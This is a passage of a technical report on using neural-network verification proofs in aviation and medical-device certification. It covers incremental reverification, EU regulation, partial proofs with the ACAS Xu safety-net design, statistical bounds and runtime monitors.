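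1. If z₁ ≤ 0, then y is at most the largest value of z₂, which is 2.
2. If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2.4x₁ ≤ 2.4.
3. If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then y = z₁ ≤ 2.

The property still holds. A fresh branch-and-bound run would have bounded five cases: these three and the two larger ones it had to split. In general, a search that splits cases in two and ends with N cases also bounds N − 1 larger ones along the way, so skipping those saves at most about half the bound calculations.

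Making better use of the old proof can save more time. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, also used it to identify splits that had helped little and to choose better ones. On average, this made verification 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. The updates to these networks were fairly small, such as storing the weights with less precision. Retraining on data from a new hospital could change a network much more and make the old cases less useful.

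Some parts of an old proof are unsafe to reuse without checking. If the 1.2s in the updated network were 1.3s, z₁ could reach 2.1. A mixed-integer encoding that kept the old limit of 2 would exclude some real inputs and could miss a counterexample. The optimised slopes and multipliers from static analysis are safer to reuse, as long as the tool recalculates the bound with the new weights and ranges. With the 1.3s, the property is false, since y = 2.6 at (1, 0). The old network's output was also largest there, so old worst cases are good first tests for an update.

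An update that widens the input range but doesn't change the weights takes much less work to verify. If x₁ may now go up to 1.2 in the original network, the old proof still covers the square, and the verifier only has to check the strip where x₁ is between 1 and 1.2. The largest output there is 2.4, so the property holds.

The best way to avoid repeating verification is to design the network so that the required property follows from its structure. For the glucose predictor with restricted weight signs, the manufacturer only has to recheck the signs after retraining. The proof for the installed software takes a little more work, because the new weights may produce different rounding errors.

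A change plan that relies on a verifier also has to cover cases where the verifier can neither prove nor disprove a property, because Le and Cao's results suggest that a tool may be able to prove fewer properties after retraining. A sensible plan would keep the old model in service in those cases and require every update to pass its tests on patient data as well.

### The European rules

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management, verification and validation. It does not prescribe a verification method. Manufacturers commonly use ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 to show that they meet these requirements. An independent organisation designated by national authorities, called a notified body, reviews the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices.

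The regulation also requires a clinical evaluation, which assesses clinical data on the device's safety, performance and benefits. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions ranges from class IIa to class III, the highest class, depending on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Closed-loop treatment systems, such as an artificial pancreas, are in class III. Their technical documentation could include a proof, but the proof could not replace the clinical evaluation.

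The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's review. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to fool the model. A local robustness proof would be direct evidence about such inputs, but the article does not require one or set the distance from an input within which the output must stay the same.

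These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules for medical devices may change again before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove these devices from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk requirements.

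The Act also has a partial counterpart to the American change plan. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. As in the United States, a proof in the original documentation would not cover the weights that the system learns later.

### How this differs from aviation

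Clinical performance carries more weight in medicine than any comparable evidence does in aviation, but the evidence does not always have to come from a clinical trial. The FDA says evidence for an AI-enabled device may come from bench, analytical, animal or clinical studies, depending on the device. In January 2026 it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of stand-alone medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Performance on patient data is still central to the FDA's draft AI guidance.

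One reason for the difference is that medical regulators weigh risks against benefits. If a manufacturer cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level, the FDA lets it argue that the device's benefits outweigh that risk. A network that misses some tumours may be worth using if doctors find more tumours with it than without it. Aviation authorities would not accept a higher chance of catastrophic failure in exchange for fuel savings. Proofs are therefore likely to matter most for devices that choose doses, where one wrong output can injure a patient directly, and less for those that help a doctor read images.

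Medical software also appears to have no counterpart to DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods. The main standards named in the FDA's software guidance cover risk management, the software life cycle and the classification of defects. Manufacturers have no comparable guidance on which tests a sound proof can replace, or on how to show that a proof about a model also applies to the installed program.

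Medical-device regulation has no equivalent of aviation's five levels of tool qualification. Manufacturers must still validate software that they use in their quality systems for its intended purpose, which would cover a verifier whose results they rely on. They have more freedom than aviation applicants do, but they must also persuade each reviewer that the tool is sound and that the property it verifies matters to patients.

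## How can incomplete proofs support a safety case?

A verifier rarely reaches a conclusive result for a whole input domain, but a safety case can still rely on a partial proof if the applicant has other evidence or a safeguard for every region the proof doesn't cover.

### An invented example with 1,000 boxes

Suppose a collision-avoidance network has a few physical inputs, such as distance and speed, and an engineer cuts its operational design domain into 1,000 boxes of equal size. These results are invented:

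| Result | Boxes |
|---|---|
| Static analysis proves the property | 920 |
| Exact analysis proves it where static analysis could not | 55 |
| Exact analysis finds a counterexample | 5 |
| Undecided | 20 |

The applicant can't claim that the network obeys its specification, but could argue for safety with five claims:

1. The 1,000 boxes cover the whole domain without gaps.
2. In 975 boxes, the installed program meets the specification.
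3. In the other 25, something else keeps the aircraft safe.
4. The aircraft stays inside the domain, or the system detects that it has left.
5. Meeting the specification is enough to avoid the hazard.

The proofs support only claim 2, and only if they account for rounding. Claim 3 needs separate evidence. Between 5 and 25 boxes contain at least one input for which the network breaks its specification. Vidot calculated the same kind of range for the braking-distance network.

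### Why 2.5% of boxes is not 2.5% of use

The 25 boxes make up 2.5% of the domain by volume, but aircraft don't spread their time evenly over it. An aircraft might spend a third of its time in these boxes if they cover common speeds and distances, or none if they cover combinations that never occur.

The network's advice may matter most in the boxes that are hard to prove. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues found that the boxes needing an exact solver were mainly in areas where ACAS Xu orders an avoiding turn.

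To estimate how often aircraft would enter the 25 boxes, the engineer can check samples of real use. If the chance of entering is p, the chance that n independent samples all miss the boxes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If none of 3,000 samples enters the boxes, the bound is about 0.1%. If one does, the bound rises to about 0.16%. A bound of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 samples, none of which enters the boxes.

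The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The samples are independent. An hour of flight recorded every second gives 3,600 samples, but neighbouring ones are almost identical, so they are worth far fewer.
- They come from the same conditions as future service. Samples from quiet airspace could give far too low a bound for a busy airport.
- The engineer fixes the boxes before looking at the samples.
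- Any sample outside all 1,000 boxes counts as an entry.

The bound is also per sample, not per flight hour. ACAS Xu makes a decision every second, so if each sample is one decision, a 0.1% chance allows an average of 3.6 entries an hour. Even a chance of 1 in 100,000 allows one entry about every 28 hours.

The network may be right almost everywhere in an unproved box, so entering one does not necessarily cause a failure. If the 975 proofs are valid, 0.1% is therefore also an upper bound on the chance of breaking the specification. Running the network 3,000 times with no violation would give the same bound without any proofs, but with the proofs, the engineer also knows where any remaining violations must be and can do something about them.

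### Options for the 25 boxes

Retraining is the obvious response to the five boxes with counterexamples, but the engineer then has to recheck the 975 proved boxes too. For the 20 undecided boxes, it makes more sense to try a longer time limit or smaller boxes first.

The applicant could also narrow the operational design domain to exclude the boxes, but this works only if someone can keep the aircraft out of them. An operator can limit the aircraft's own speed but not the intruder's, and no pilot could follow a rule that excludes 25 scattered combinations of distance, angle and speed. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) gives an example where a restriction helps. Its method finds encounters in which the prototype fails by working backwards from unsafe states. Under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own velocity, it can guarantee safety for a version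 of the prototype that rounds the encounter's state to a grid.

The remaining option is to detect during operation when the input enters one of the 25 boxes and switch to a fallback. If the network has only a few physical inputs, detection takes only a few comparisons with the box boundaries. The fallback must be safe in those boxes and must act in time. A human expert could take over in time from a network that recommends a drug dose every 12 hours, but not from one that has seconds to avoid another aircraft.

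### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

Damour and colleagues designed a version of ACAS Xu with such a fallback. They used the original lookup table as the specification, since it is already part of the standard for the system. The network gives the advice wherever they have verified it against the table, and an extract from the table, called the safety net, gives it everywhere else. The design works like this:

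1. Cut the input space along the values at which the table has entries, so that every corner of a box is a table entry.
2. For each box, use DeepPoly to check that the network can give only advisories that the table gives at one of the corners.
3. Run an exact solver, Reluplex or Planet, on the boxes that DeepPoly leaves undecided.
4. Store every box that still has no proof, along with its part of the table.
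5. In flight, check whether the current input is in a stored box. If it is, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

Damour and colleagues tested this for horizontal turns with both aircraft at fixed speeds, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. For each network design, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours. They report that the stored boxes take up about 4 kB for each of their two preferred designs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) give 162 kB and 39 kB for the same work in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. All of these sizes are negligible compared with the full table's 4 GB.

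The fixed speeds make the problem much easier. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, a set of slides by one of the designers, gives results for further networks, including some with varying speeds:

| Network | Fixed speeds, 304,000 boxes | Varying speeds, about 36.8 million boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Original ACAS Xu networks | 84% proved in 5 days | More than a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% proved in 17 hours | 93.4% proved in 29 days |
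| "deellip" | 92% proved in 26 minutes | 92.9% proved in 3 days |

The labels probably refer to training on adversarial examples and to a training library that limits how quickly the output can change. The "deellip" networks lose very few proofs in exchange for saving a lot of time, which matters if the manufacturer expects to retrain.

With varying speeds, even the best result left about 2.4 million boxes for the safety net. Damour and colleagues store each three-dimensional box as two corners, which takes 24 bytes. A five-dimensional box would take 40 bytes in that format, so the boxes alone would take up about 97 MB, compared with 3 MB for the networks. This might still be practical, since Christensen and colleagues mention a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory.

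The check in step 2 is weaker than exact agreement with the table. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so a proof determines the network's answer. In the other boxes, the network may give any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. If the advisory is a strong left turn at one corner and no alert at another, the network could give no alert right next to the strong-left-turn corner.

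Christensen and colleagues use a simpler method for two open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They run each network on every grid point of its table and store the points where it is wrong. The best networks got at least 97% of the points right. Together, a network and its stored points took up almost three orders of magnitude less space than the table for turns, and more than one order less for climbs and descents. This method needs no verifier, but its guarantee covers only the grid points. An aircraft is almost always between grid points, so the installed system would have to round its inputs to the grid to keep the guarantee.

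In both designs, the network inherits any fault in the table. A formal analysis of another ACAS X table found situations in which following its advice could lead to a near collision.

Damour and colleagues also wrote a safety case for their system, with 120 claims, pieces of reasoning and items of evidence. Their notation includes "defeaters", which are reasons why a conclusion might be false. One defeater is that matching a standardised table may not be enough to show the system is safe, and they respond by comparing the two systems in simulated encounters. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) adapts this kind of argument to the draft joint standard for machine learning.

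### Do undecided boxes count for anything?

The hybrid design adds a box to the safety net whether the solver found a counterexample or ran out of time before deciding, so a weak verifier increases memory use without reducing safety.

Hours of searching without finding a counterexample are weak evidence that none exists, though an applicant without a fallback might rely on this argument. DeepPoly failed mostly where the scores of competing advisories were close, which is also where a small error is most likely to change the advice.

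When branch and bound stops early, the bound it has reached can still be useful. If the required limit is y ≤ 2.5 and the search stops with an upper bound of 2.6, the engineer has proved y ≤ 2.6 for the input box being checked. The safety case can use this result if the engineer can give a physical reason why outputs up to 2.6 are safe there.

Tests aimed at the unproved boxes can also help. Suppose the engineer simulates 300 independent entries into the 25 boxes and sees no violation. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation, once inside, is about 1%. Combined with the 0.1% bound on entering, this gives

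0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000,

with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Testing the network without the proofs would take about 230,000 samples for the same bound and confidence. The saving depends on the simulator producing entries in the same proportions as real use, which is hard to check if no real sample has ever entered the boxes.

### Can a proof replace tests?

Christensen and colleagues argue that because their construction checks every grid point, it meets several of EASA's verification objectives without a separate verification campaign. Damour and colleagues had proofs but still kept their simulations.

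A proof can reasonably replace tests that check the same property of the same program. If the network provably gives the right advisory for every input in a box, another thousand tests inside that box add very little. The proof cannot replace tests of the sensors, the hardware or the pilot's response.

The installed system is worth some testing even in the proved boxes, because a single failure there would show that the verifier is unsound, that someone installed the wrong weights, or that rounding has broken the property. Authorities already allow sound analysis to replace some tests of conventional software, so the dispute is mainly about whether the proofs for networks are reliable enough.

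### How do proofs fit failure-rate targets?

A proof doesn't provide a failure rate. One view is that it doesn't need to, because aviation assigns software an assurance level instead of a failure probability. On this view, a proof counts as evidence that developers have found and removed errors.

The opposing view is that machine learning has too many sources of uncertainty for this. Pagetti (2022) reports in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* that industry and certification experts studied a network that reads railway signals and concluded that a careful development process was not enough. They proposed including statistical guarantees in the probabilistic safety assessment.

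The two can meet in a calculation for the 1,000 boxes. If the proofs are valid and the aircraft stays in the domain, the chance of a dangerous output in one decision is at most

P(entering an unproved box) × P(the switch or fallback fails, given entry).

If the chance of entry is 0.1% and the chance that the switch or fallback fails is one in a million, the combined chance is one in a billion per decision. At one decision a second, that is about 4 in a million per flight hour, thousands of times too high for a catastrophic failure. Sampling more flights would help, but not nearly enough. The argument has to rest mainly on the switch and fallback, which are conventional software that developers can build to a high assurance level.

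The formula also leaves out the chance that a proof is wrong. Nobody has a credible figure for this, and a wrong proof would affect every aircraft that carries the same network.

### Do two tools that share code count as independent?

An applicant could run two verifiers on every box and argue that both are unlikely to be wrong at once. Suppose each reports a false proof once in a thousand cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong once in a million cases. If a tenth of each verifier's errors come from code they share, both are wrong about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as with independent errors.

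The tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected show that the tools overlap in several ways. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can both call Gurobi, so a bug in that solver could affect both. NNV and nnenum are separate programs, but both use star sets, so an error in the underlying theory could make both give wrong results. Every tool in the competition also reads the network from the same ONNX file. If the export to that file is wrong, all of them will verify the wrong network.

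Competition results can't measure how often such shared errors occur, because nobody notices a false proof that every tool reports.

Verification tools can therefore be more or less independent, and the applicant should list what they share instead of just counting the tools. A small, separate program that checks proof certificates is often better evidence than a second verifier, because it can catch a false proof regardless of which error in the search produced it. The checker still depends on the same network file and specification.

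### The case for probabilistic guarantees

Conformal prediction, the statistical technique behind one of NNV's methods, gives a probabilistic guarantee. The engineer runs the network on n samples and records the largest error. If the next sample comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 errors. The chance that it exceeds the recorded maximum is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1% for 999 samples.

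That 0.1% is an average over all the sets of samples the engineer might have drawn, and the actual set may be unrepresentative. To have 95% confidence in a 0.1% bound for the actual set, the engineer needs about 3,000 samples. Pagetti's 2022 slides make the same distinction and describe a guarantee for one particular input as the ideal, although a statistical method would require the distribution of inputs to provide that guarantee. A proof covers every input in a proved box, whatever the distribution.

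The main advantage of probabilistic methods is that they only have to run the network, so they work on image networks far too large for exact analysis. But their guarantees fail if conditions change. A proof is better evidence for a small controller with clear safety rules, but a probabilistic guarantee may be the only one available for a large image classifier.

### The case for runtime monitors

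A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and triggers a fallback when it detects a problem. The check in the hybrid ACAS Xu design is an unusually precise monitor because verification has already produced an exact list of the boxes where the network isn't trusted. A system that uses camera images has no such list.

Pagetti argues that a monitor for an image network should detect cases where that particular network is likely to be wrong. Many monitors look for inputs that are unlike the training data, but nobody has clearly defined how much an image must change before it counts as different, and a network may be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one. The monitors that are best at recognising unfamiliar images are not always the best at preventing errors.

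The monitor's threshold also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a network is wrong 1% of the time, and its monitor rejects 95% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. Only 0.05% of all outputs are wrong and accepted, but the monitor rejects 5.9% of outputs, and about five out of six of those are correct. For a drone looking for an emergency landing site, each false rejection could rule out a safe place to land. Pagetti's group therefore measures both safety and how often the mission succeeds. According to the slides, many studies never choose a threshold, so they do not evaluate the monitor that a manufacturer would install.

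Other monitors track the aircraft instead of the network. In run-time assurance, a simpler controller takes over when the aircraft gets too close to an unsafe state, whatever the reason. This can protect against errors that the network's specification missed and inputs outside the 1,000 boxes. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses run-time assurance as a way to reduce risk, but calls for more research on real-time monitoring.

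Run-time assurance works only if a safe action still exists when the monitor reacts. An applicant can try to prove this for the simpler controller with conventional methods, without analysing the network. Proofs about the network still help by reducing how often the fallback has to act, and they matter most where no simple controller could recover in time.
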